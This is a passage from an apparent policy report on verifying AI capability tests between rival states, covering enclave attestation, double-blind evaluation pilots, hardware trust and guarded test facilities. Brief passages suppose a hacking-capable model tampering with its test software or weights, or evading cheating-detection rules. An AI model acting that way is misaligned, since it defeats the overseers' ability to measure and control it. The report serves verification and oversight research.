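RAND concludes from its model that states should develop penalties and rewards that apply after AGI arrives and depend on how each state behaved before it. They should do so early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. RAND also concludes that states need domestic oversight, because a government that can't see what its own companies are training can't prove anything about it to a rival. Whether restraint is possible depends on the rival that has more to lose from transparency, so RAND recommends investing in ways to demonstrate compliance without exposing secrets, such as confidential computing and trusted hardware.

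## Running the test inside a secure enclave

Confidential computing, which RAND recommends, means running programs inside secure enclaves. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt the file to calculate with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it from memory. A capability test has this problem because the processor must calculate with the model's weights to answer each question. Some methods can calculate on data that stay encrypted, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged them too immature for large models.

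### How an enclave hides data and identifies its software

When an enclave starts, the processor generates a new encryption key and keeps it in dedicated hardware that no software can read. The program works on decrypted data inside the enclave, and the processor encrypts whatever leaves for main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A technician who removed the memory modules would find only encrypted data. When the enclave stops, the processor destroys the key.

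Each side needs to know exactly which software is running in the enclave before sending in any secrets, because memory encryption doesn't reveal what that software is doing. If the software sent the weights to a foreign server, the processor would still encrypt the software's memory correctly.

Measurement supplies this information. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, so that the firmware hashes the operating system and the operating system hashes the application. The chip combines these hashes in a register, usually by the rule

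R_new = H(R_old ‖ h),

where h is the hash of the next layer, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any layer, or the order in which the layers load, changes the final value.

The chip then signs the register values to produce a report called an attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test of one of Google's models, explains the signing. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The report also contains a random number chosen by the person checking it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It includes a public encryption key that the enclave generated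 at start-up, and only the enclave that produced the report can open a file encrypted with that key.

A register value is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. Each government could then compile the program itself and work out what value to expect. Where that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code, or choosing a program that a third party has already vetted. They warn that if one party builds the program alone, the others can't be sure the builder didn't add code to reveal their data.

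The two sides also have to check everything the program depends on, including the firmware and the operating system. Engineers call all of this the trusted computing base and try to keep it small. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that still accepts remote logins, so an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed its measurement. Files loaded after measurement create the same risk. The security firm Trail of Bits found such a flaw in WhatsApp's enclave system (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The chip's firmware is closed-source, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

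Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor (CPU). Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, can form an enclave of their own. The CPU's enclave encrypts the weights and questions before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in its private memory and switches off its debugging features while it works.

### One test from start to signed result

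Suppose the tested state has published the commitment c for its model, and the inspecting side has committed to 100 hacking tasks.

The two sides first agree on the program that will load both files, run the model and score its answers. Both read the source code, compile it and record the register values they expect. The tested state can supply a mock model with made-up weights that takes the same inputs and returns outputs of the same form, so the inspecting side can write its part of the code without seeing the real model.

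One side then starts the enclave on a machine it controls. Trask and colleagues point out that the host's only special power is to switch the enclave off. A state that expected its model to fail could cut the electricity every time and claim a power failure, so the treaty should count repeated interruptions as a refusal to be tested. The enclave should also send the result to both sides at once, or the host could read a bad score and shut the machine down before the other side received it.

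Before sending anything, each side asks for an attestation and checks the manufacturer's certificate, the random number it supplied and the register values. If any of these differs from what it expected, it sends nothing.

Each side then sends its secret file to the enclave. Encrypting hundreds of gigabytes with the enclave's public key would be slow, so the sender encrypts the file with a new symmetric key, which can both encrypt and decrypt, and uses the public key to encrypt only that short key. The enclave recovers the symmetric key and uses it to decrypt the file. It then checks the hash of the weights against c and the hash of the tasks against the inspecting side's commitment, and stops if either hash doesn't match.

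Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another arrangement, in which the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage and a separate key server releases the key only to an enclave with the right attestation. A cloud provider's key server is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the model owner's administrator account could rewrite the release rule and obtain the key. A state would therefore do better to run its own key server, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping such a server offline until someone needs the weights.

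Once the hashes match, the program runs the model on the tasks. The model and the scoring code run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave where they can't tamper with the software that computes the hashes. After the last task, the enclave has the chip sign a record, called the signed result, that contains the register values, the two commitments, the score and the random numbers. Any country that trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature without seeing the weights or the tasks, but it also needs to know what software the register values stand for.

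The program outputs only the signed result. The host then shuts down the enclave, and the processor discards the memory key, so any data left in memory is unreadable.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge turned this idea into a protocol and built a working version. They designed it for a company, its auditor, a regulator and the public, but the same steps would suit a treaty. The protocol has three stages, and the enclave issues an attestation at the end of each.

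| Stage | What the enclave does | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | Compresses the model into a smaller version | The hashes of the full and the compressed model |
| Audit | Runs the audit code and questions on the model | The hashes of the model, the code and the questions, with the result |
| Inference | Answers a user's prompt after the audit | The hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result |

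The enclave posts the attestations from the first two stages to a public log. At the inference stage, a new enclave downloads them, hashes the model that its owner has loaded, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Anyone who sends it a question therefore gets evidence that the answer came from an audited model. A treaty body could use this stage to check that the model a state deploys is the one that passed. This works only until the state modifies the model.

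A treaty version would need to fix a gap in the published pseudocode. Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit attestation binds the result to the hashes, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function and publishes the score separately. An implementation that followed it literally would produce a valid signature that didn't cover the score, so a cheating state could attach a lower score. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out details that they say a real system needs, such as protection against replayed messages.

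Their prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights, in an Amazon enclave that used four CPU cores and no GPU. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary CPUs and on a GPU. Speeds are given in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each about four characters of English.

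| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary CPU, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. Most of the delay came from working without a GPU, which was about 110 times faster than the enclave. The enclave also cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, according to Schnabl and colleagues' table. They state the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12).

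Time would be a bigger problem than money. If each of the 100 hacking tasks took a million tokens, which is plausible for a model that works for hours, the whole test would cost $5,800 in the enclave, which a government could easily afford. But at 1.84 tokens a second, each task would take more than six days, and a single machine would need about 21 months to finish them all. On the GPU, each task would take less than an hour and a half.

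Schnabl and colleagues guessed that GPU enclaves would reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. More recently, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported much lower overhead in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for the enclave-hosting company Tinfoil. Their trial used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by about a third when the examiners also recorded the model's internal activity.

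### What a score on a compressed model certifies

To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Meta's released model in the enclave, with each weight rounded from 16 bits to 4. This shrinks the 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to 4 and changes the model's hash. The signed result therefore certifies that the compressed model, run with particular settings on particular questions, scored 51.4%.

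On a GPU, the model scored 58.9% on the same questions, 7.5 percentage points higher than in the enclave. With 500 questions, the statistical error on each score is about 2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the lower precision used in the enclave and to differences in how much text the model could take in at once. If a treaty capped MMLU accuracy at 55% with no margin, this model would pass in the enclave and fail on the GPU.

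The attestation from the prepare stage only partly solves this. It shows that the compressed file came from the declared weights by an agreed method, so the state can't substitute a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the two perform equally well. Schnabl and colleagues want the attestation to persuade others that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation of auditing the full one. But a state trying to stay under a cap would want to compress its model as much as possible, so a pass for the compressed model is weak evidence that the full model is under the cap. A failure is stronger evidence that the full model exceeds it, because compression seldom makes a model more capable.

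The score also depends on the grading rule. The 51.4% score includes replies the grading program couldn't read, which were marked wrong. Excluding them raises the score to 57.4%, which implies that about one reply in ten was unreadable. As with cheating attempts, a state that wants a low score gains from every answer the examiners can't use. Two governments could settle both issues by testing the model at the precision the state actually uses and agreeing beforehand on how to treat unreadable replies.

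### The double-blind pilots

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried a GPU enclave with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret ones, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Agreeing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that were spent moving the files and running the model. OpenMined acknowledges in its account of the first double-blind evaluation that, because the files were public, the trial could not show whether two organisations would trust the system with real secrets.

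Google, OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the benchmark developer MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute announced such a test in August 2026. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave in Google's own cloud. The machine had an Intel processor with memory encryption and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues describe the weights as uncompressed, so the results should apply to the model itself.

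AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. These prompts had never been given to any model. They were requests for help with things like chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's replies, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

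In AVERI's test, the enclave released the model's replies, not just a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of quantitative data, and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test also didn't measure what a capability cap would limit. A model can do well on AILuminate by refusing harmful requests it could fulfil, whereas a treaty test would have to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

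### Approving code that the other side cannot read

The pilot's most original contribution was a way for each side to approve code it isn't allowed to read. Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. But each side needs some assurance that the other's code won't send the first side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues note that even secret software consists of simple operations. Code that runs a language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, using functions from public libraries. A list of approved operations can include those functions and leave out every function that could open a network connection. The model's owner blacks out the secret parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that they use only operations on the list. The evaluator still can't see how the hidden code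 works, but knows it has no direct way to send the test questions out.

Restricting the hidden code to an approved list of operations protects secrets much better than it protects the accuracy of a score. Code that used only approved operations, such as addition and multiplication, could still make the score too low, for example by adding random noise to the model's calculations whenever a question mentioned computer networks. A state under a capability cap would have good reason to do this. The treaty could require the state to run the same code, identified by its hash, wherever it uses the model, but inspectors would then need a way to check that it did.

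ANSSI points out that an enclave's initial code isn't secret, but that a running enclave can fetch hidden code from encrypted storage. The start-up measurement doesn't cover this later code, so the enclave has to check and hash it separately.

### Where the pilot fell short of its design

Trask and colleagues are open about the differences between the system they designed and the one they ran.

| Design | Pilot |
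|---|---|
| Hidden code uses only approved operations | Some of Google's proprietary code remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted" |
| Anyone can rebuild the trusted software from public source and get the same file | The builds needed private signing keys, so outsiders could not reproduce them |
| Each side checks the attestation itself, without a central service | Google's services signed and verified the attestation |

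Rewriting Gemini to use only public library functions would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. Google had published the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders had validated the build process, so AVERI did not have to rely only on Google's word about the builds.

Together, though, these gaps gave Google a lot of control. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and vouched for the enclave. That may be acceptable when the main worry is that test questions will accidentally end up in training data. If a government hosted the test of its own model in the same way, the inspectors would be relying on the party they were supposed to check.

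Trask and colleagues report that the system ran with less than 5% overhead, but that figure comes from Nvidia's earlier work on the H100, and they didn't publish a measurement of their own. They describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

### Long tasks, large models and hostile states

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in their announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the method will matter most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies. Neither the Cambridge prototype nor the pilots came close to the conditions of a treaty test on hacking.

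All of these trials used short prompts. A serious hacking test would give the model tools and hours to try to break into a network of computers. That network would have to run inside the enclave, or in others connected to it, because the model mustn't reach the outside world. Both sides would have to review all the extra software. They would also need a new way to catch cheating, since human reviewers like METR's can't read a run that never leaves the enclave. They could write automatic rules for spotting cheating, which a clever model might evade, or let a few trusted reviewers read the transcripts, which would reveal more about the model and the tasks.

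A model skilled at hacking might also attack the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its test software or its weights, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. A hash taken at start-up wouldn't detect such a change, because it describes the software only as it was loaded. The remote-login example in their paper shows how someone could change software after that point. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself as it ran, using a program the model couldn't reach.

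Size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, needs a terabyte of memory for the weights alone, which takes 13 H100s. At 16 bits it needs 25. The GLM-5.1 trial shows that an enclave can already span eight GPUs, but the largest models need several machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between GPUs out of their design guide. In the write-up of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary information about the model. They propose a cluster of many machines with encrypted connections as the next step.

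Everyone involved in these trials also wanted them to succeed. Google hoped to show that outsiders could trust its test results, and when part of its code couldn't be inspected, AVERI could reasonably accept that. Between rival governments, such code might end the test. Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol to resist an attacker who can intercept messages and has physical access to the machine, but they only argued that it would and didn't have anyone attack the prototype. They also excluded attacks that simply stop the service, which a host state could carry out by switching off the machine. A state that kept the test machine in its own building could work on the chips for months with laboratory equipment, and if it extracted a signing key, it could sign any score it liked.

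## Whether rival states can trust the enclave hardware

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company, don't want its staff to read their data, and trust the processor's manufacturer. A typical customer, such as a hospital that keeps patient records on a rented machine, can rely on the chip's signature because the manufacturer has little to gain by deceiving it.

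The usual threat to an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a service provider that cuts corners for commercial reasons. When governments test each other's models under a treaty, the threat is a state that may have physical access to the data centre, leverage over chip makers and large intelligence services. Gloria Z (2026) makes this comparison in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post on the blog of MIRI's governance team.

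### Where the commercial assumptions fail

Anyone who can certify signing keys, as the manufacturer does, can produce a valid attestation for any software without owning a chip. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise warns that the protocol does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together.

If the inspections ran on chips from Nvidia, an American company, China would be at risk whichever country's model was inspected. Nvidia might help Washington forge a low score when China inspected an American model, and a hidden function in the chips might help copy the weights when the United States inspected a Chinese one. The United States would face the same risks if the chips came from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon.

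Closed firmware makes these suspicions hard to settle, because the two governments can't compile it themselves and predict its hash, as they can for the test program. Baker and colleagues add that firmware measures itself when a machine starts, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. Manufacturers can patch some firmware, but they usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon. A treaty would therefore need a list of acceptable firmware versions and a quick way to remove a version from it.

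The tested state may also have the machine in its own building. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current enclaves, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes in general terms. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia does not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Cloud companies rely on locked cages and security cameras, which help against a dishonest employee but not against a state that owns them.

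### Forged results and leaked secrets

If the enclave hardware is compromised, an attacker could use the signing key to forge a result showing that a model over the limit complies, or read the running enclave's memory and leak the weights or test questions. An attacker may be able to do one without the other.

A forged attestation can also cause a leak if it comes before the sides send their secret files, because each side would then send its file to a fake enclave that could decrypt it.

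The parties can correct a false pass by testing again, and they can replace leaked questions at some expense, but they can't take back leaked weights. This is a good reason to let the tested state host the machine. As long as that state controls what leaves the building, its weights stay there, and the remaining likely leak is of the other side's questions. The tested state has already committed to its weights, so reading the questions during the test would not help it change the model being tested, though it could use them to prepare its next model.

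### Using enclaves from several vendors

The parties could run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers and accept a pass only if all of them report one. Suppose there are k platforms, and an attacker can break each with probability p, independently of the others. To forge a pass, the attacker has to break all of them, which happens with probability p^k. But each platform holds a full copy of the weights and questions, so breaking any one of them causes a leak. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%:

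| Platforms | Chance of a forged pass | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Using three platforms instead of one makes a forged pass 100 times less likely but a leak nearly three times more likely. An inspecting side that mainly feared a false pass would want three platforms, while a state sending its weights abroad would want one. If the tested state hosts all the machines, the leak risk in the last column applies mostly to the test questions, and the trade-off looks much better for both sides.

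The 27% is also the chance that an attacker could tamper with at least one of three platforms and make the results disagree. Platforms that no one has tampered with may disagree too, because different chips round results differently and a model near the pass mark could land on either side of it. The treaty would have to specify what happens when results disagree, perhaps a retest on other machines.

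The calculation may greatly understate the chance of forgery because it treats the platforms as independent, and one government may have influence over several manufacturers. If the United States were the tested state and the platforms came from Intel, AMD and Hygon, China might assume that the US government could get help from both American companies. The chance of a forged pass would then be 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 10%, the same as with the Hygon machine alone. Adding a third American vendor would not lower it.

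The platforms may also share parts. If all three processors offload their calculations to Nvidia GPUs, one flaw in the GPU affects every result. Hygon's processors are based on a design licensed from AMD. All the platforms would also run the same test program, with the same bugs. If there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw compromises all three platforms, and the separate risks stay as before, the chance of a forged pass rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

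Another approach is to divide the secrets so that no single platform holds all of them. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype that runs across Intel's SGX and TDX enclaves and Hygon's CSV. It uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into n pieces such that any t + 1 of them can rebuild it and t or fewer reveal nothing. TeeDAO sets n at 3t + 1, so with t = 1 there are four machines and an attacker must break two. If each breaks independently with probability 10%, the chance of a leak is about 5%, compared with 34% if all four held full copies. If a signing key were shared in the same way, the chance of forgery would also be about 5%.

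But the prototype has only three platforms, so at least two of its four machines must share one. An exploit that worked on every machine of that platform would yield two pieces of the secret, enough to rebuild it. The same problem arises at any size, because with 3t + 1 machines on three platforms, one platform has at least t + 1 of them. Xu and colleagues assume that different hardware versions need different exploits and that the attacker never controls more than t machines. They point out that past attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves exploited different weaknesses. That is reasonable evidence about accidental flaws, but weak evidence about what a government could do by putting pressure on several companies.

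Running a model on divided weights is also slow. Each machine can add shared numbers on its own, but the machines have to exchange messages to multiply them, and running a language model is mostly multiplication. Xu and colleagues report an overhead of up to 18%, but they measure it against ordinary computation on shared secrets, which these messages already slow down. In the near term, secret sharing looks more useful for protecting the weights' decryption key between tests. During a test, some enclave would still have to hold a whole copy of the weights.

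### Checking a finished chip against its design

If rivals can't trust a manufacturer, they could ask it to publish the chip design and then check that the chips match it. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would compare the scans with the published layout, then check that the layout works as the design specifies. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can't use the method on the ones that run the test.

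Random selection partly makes up for that. Suppose the tested state delivers 100 chips, and inspectors choose one for the test and take apart 20 others. A state that altered one chip would have a 1% chance of getting it into the test. Altering more would raise that chance, but also the chance that inspectors find one. The state's best option is to alter four, which gives it about a 2% chance that the test runs on an altered chip and none of the 20 dismantled chips is altered. Baker and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H100 at $30,000, so destroying 20 would cost $600,000.

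That figure assumes the microscope would reveal any alteration. The best public evidence comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four manufactured chips with their layouts. According to Electronics For You, they found every change in the chips with features of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. They had trouble with the 28-nanometre chip.

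Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) reanalysed the images with a better method and detected every change in all four chips. They also found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same in the images, and these were more common at the smallest size. They attribute this largely to the cell designs, so sharper images would not necessarily help. Designers of a high-security chip can avoid the confusable cells with little overhead.

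Current AI chips have far smaller features than 28 nanometres, and an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so inspectors would probably have to limit themselves to the part of the chip that holds keys and signs reports. Both studies also assume that the original design is honest, which is in doubt when the designer is a rival's company. Open designs for security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, make the design easier to examine. But Baker and colleagues warn that the open component could be a decoy, so inspectors must also confirm that it controls the rest of the chip.

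### Enclosures and add-on devices

Checking the chip before the test does not stop the host from altering it afterwards, so the machine also needs a protective enclosure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident but need not be tamper-proof, in line with the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear sites. If seals or cameras showed that someone had opened the machine, the parties would throw out its result.

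Detecting tampering after the fact protects against forged scores much better than against leaked weights. The parties can cancel a score when they find a broken seal, but they cannot recover weights that have already been copied. To prevent leaks, the enclosure has to react while the intrusion is happening.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a device, known as FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", which handles everything that goes in or out of the chip. The guarantee processor encrypts the chip's data and signs claims about the chip's work, such as a test score. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secrets inside, including the signing key, and can permanently disable the chip.

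With this design, the treaty parties need to trust a small open-source guarantee processor rather than the AI chip's manufacturer. Experts from each side would review the design together, take sample devices apart, and oversee the factories. Any data leaked by hidden code in the AI chip would have to pass through the guarantee processor, which could block it. The AI chip could still be designed to make errors that lower the model's score, so the inspecting side might want to repeat part of the test on a different make of chip.

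FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years, and say early versions may have to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that devices able to monitor a chip's work would take two to five years, and that a simpler version, fitted to existing chips, could be designed and tested in less than two. The second part of the FlexHEG study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), still listed the tamper-evident enclosure and the trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects. In April 2026, Ansari rated both FlexHEG and treaty-grade enclaves on AI chips as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. He notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic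 passes through a second processor.

A capability test needs much less of this hardware than other treaty checks would. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs 25 H100s at 16-bit precision. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even prototype quantities of secure hardware could support evaluations between states. Checking that a state uses the same model everywhere after the test would take far more devices.

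### Whether commercial products are a good starting point

Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a MIRI fellowship and does not speak for the institute, argues for building on what companies already sell. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published designs that use enclaves to show customers that the companies can't read their conversations with an AI. The customer's app checks an attestation before it sends anything, and a treaty inspector would do much the same check. The companies have commercial reasons to solve problems that would also arise in a treaty test, such as fitting large models into enclaves and letting outsiders check their software without revealing trade secrets. Governments could then add their own requirements to equipment already in use, which is easier than persuading companies to adopt something costly that their customers don't want.

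Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Outsiders can't see how a vendor designs and manufactures its chips, so publishing the software only moves their trust from the cloud company to the chip maker. Letting an inspector into the factory would help that inspector, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector. Gloria Z treats most software flaws as hard problems with known solutions, and open chip designs as achievable with enough money and will, but finds no settled answer to the vendors' control of the keys. One possibility is to derive each chip's key from tiny, random variations in its manufacture, so that the vendor never has to install one.

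The commercial argument is persuasive for the software and for protection against the machine's operator. It is weaker for protection against the chip maker, which earns little from customers who want that protection. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its product resist extreme adversaries. Governments would probably have to pay for this protection, and they could start with the small number of machines needed for a test.

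Commercial enclaves may already be good enough for allies, or for a trial with a model whose leak would not matter to either side. When a treaty between rivals depends on the test, a valid signature from one vendor's chip is not enough evidence that the model passed. Scher and Thiergart warn that if existing AI chips have flaws nobody can repair, secure testing could be several years away. In the meantime, rivals could repeat the test on isolated machines that both sides guard, to keep any leaked data from getting out.

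## Testing in a neutral facility or in front of inspectors

Rivals that can't trust each other's chips can put the machines in a guarded room. A chip may still contain hidden functions, but it can't leak anything if no signal can leave the room. Both sides then depend on whoever controls the doors, the staff and the cables. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who controls the site | What comes out | Link to the declared model |
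|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors watch the developer run the test | Test tasks and a few inspectors | The tested state | A score, and whatever the inspectors remember | A hash computed on a device the inspectors brought |
| Both sides use a mutually trusted data centre | Weights, code and tasks | The inspecting side runs the machines, and the tested state guards the space around them | A score that both sides see | A hash computed on the inspecting side's machines |
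| The tested state runs the test, and an isolated cluster repeats a random sample | Weights, and records of the chosen tasks | The tested state owns the building, and both sides check the cables | "Match" or "no match" for each chosen task | The declared weights must reproduce the recorded answers |
| A jointly built AI evaluator does the testing | Weights, tasks and the evaluator | Whoever controls the room that hosts it | A verdict | A hash computed before the evaluator starts |

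### Inspectors beside the developer's staff

The simplest arrangement needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could observe the evaluation alongside the developer's researchers, which would improve on letting the developer report its own score. The inspectors bring the tasks on the day, watch the screens and perhaps read the code, while the developer's staff load the model and type the commands.

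The state controls the software that displays the hash, so it could show the inspectors the right one while a weaker model in the next room answered their questions. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the server themselves, checking that no cable leads out of it, and computing the hash on a laptop they brought. The state would object to a foreign laptop reading its weights, so it could keep the laptop afterwards and let the inspectors leave with only the 64-character hash. They would still have to take the state's word that the server ran the file they had hashed and had no other model in hidden storage.

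Harack and colleagues describe options ranging from fully automated checks to human assessors with wide freedom to explore. The inspecting side trusts a person more than a fixed program, but the tested state fears that the person will remember or pass on more than the verdict. Nuclear inspectors have faced similar suspicion for decades, and Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the inspected state accompany them continuously. Scher and Thiergart also mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

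I think watching the test is good enough between allies, and useful between rivals as a first step. It would catch careless cheating, and a state that staged a fake test would have to rely on every technician involved to keep quiet.

### Carrying the model to a room that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", which splits control between the two sides. The inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the score. Someone the tested state trusts manages an outer room around the cluster. They block all wired and radio signals, possibly with a metal enclosure called a Faraday cage, and search the operators for storage devices as they leave. They also supervise the operators to make sure the monitors show only what the two sides agreed.

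Testing in a secure room removes much of the need for a chip that both governments trust. If the United States tested a Chinese model on American chips, China would not have to trust the chips as long as it trusted that only the score could leave the room. A guard might still take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that a state already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

The tested state brings its weights to the facility on encrypted drives and supplies the key once the drives are inside. The inspecting side's computer then checks the hash of the weights against the published commitment. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be difficult to ensure that the state has brought the right model, and the state could still use a different one at home.

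After the test, a rival's computers contain a readable copy of the weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes how to check that a machine has erased its memory. The checker fills all of the memory with random data, then requests samples from random places, which the machine must return by a deadline. A machine that had kept some of the weights would not have room for all the random data, so it would fail some of the requests. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. For a model worth billions, the tested state could insist on destroying the drives instead.

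The parties also have to choose which country will host the testing room. Harack and colleagues note that a party leaving an agreement might seize whatever is on its territory. That would put the weights at risk in the inspecting country, or the test questions and computers at risk in the tested country. As with enclaves, losing the weights would be worse, which favours putting the room in the tested country. A third country would avoid both seizures if it stayed neutral, but the weights would have to be sent there, within reach of its intelligence service. Cankaya prefers rooms inside the tested state's own facilities, so that secret data never leave even in encrypted form. However, each additional room is another place that could leak.

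### Repeating a random sample of the test

The tested state could also run the whole test on its own machines, as long as the inspecting side could repeat parts of it later. Cankaya's draft describes such a system for monitoring everything an AI data centre does. A capability test would be a small part of what it monitors. The basic approach is to record everything and check a random sample afterwards.

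A group of servers with perhaps a few hundred AI chips sits inside a boundary that data can cross only over monitored optical fibres. On each fibre, a passive splitter (at its simplest, two fused strands of glass) sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. It runs no software and doesn't separate test answers from other traffic, which leaves very little for an attacker to exploit.

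The tested state receives a copy of everything the tap sends. It calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap had hidden stolen data in them. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their spare digits could carry a message. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives. The state keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which task. Because the inspectors already have the hashes, the state has committed to its records before it knows which ones they will choose.

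After the test, the inspecting side chooses tasks at random and sends its choice to an isolated audit room in the tested state's building. The request travels over a one-way link that has only a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. The tested state can watch the fibre to confirm that nothing comes back along it. The tested state then feeds the recorded traffic and the weights into the room.

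The room contains at least three small clusters built from different hardware and software. Each side trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another. Each cluster checks the records against the committed hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded questions, and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If a recorded answer came from a weaker model, the declared model would not reproduce it.

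This work needs powerful AI chips, which neither government can inspect fully. Cankaya therefore pairs each set of AI chips with a much simpler computer that its owner trusts. The simple computer sends the chips the question but not the recorded answer, and does the comparison itself, so a doctored chip doesn't have the answer it would need to fake a match.

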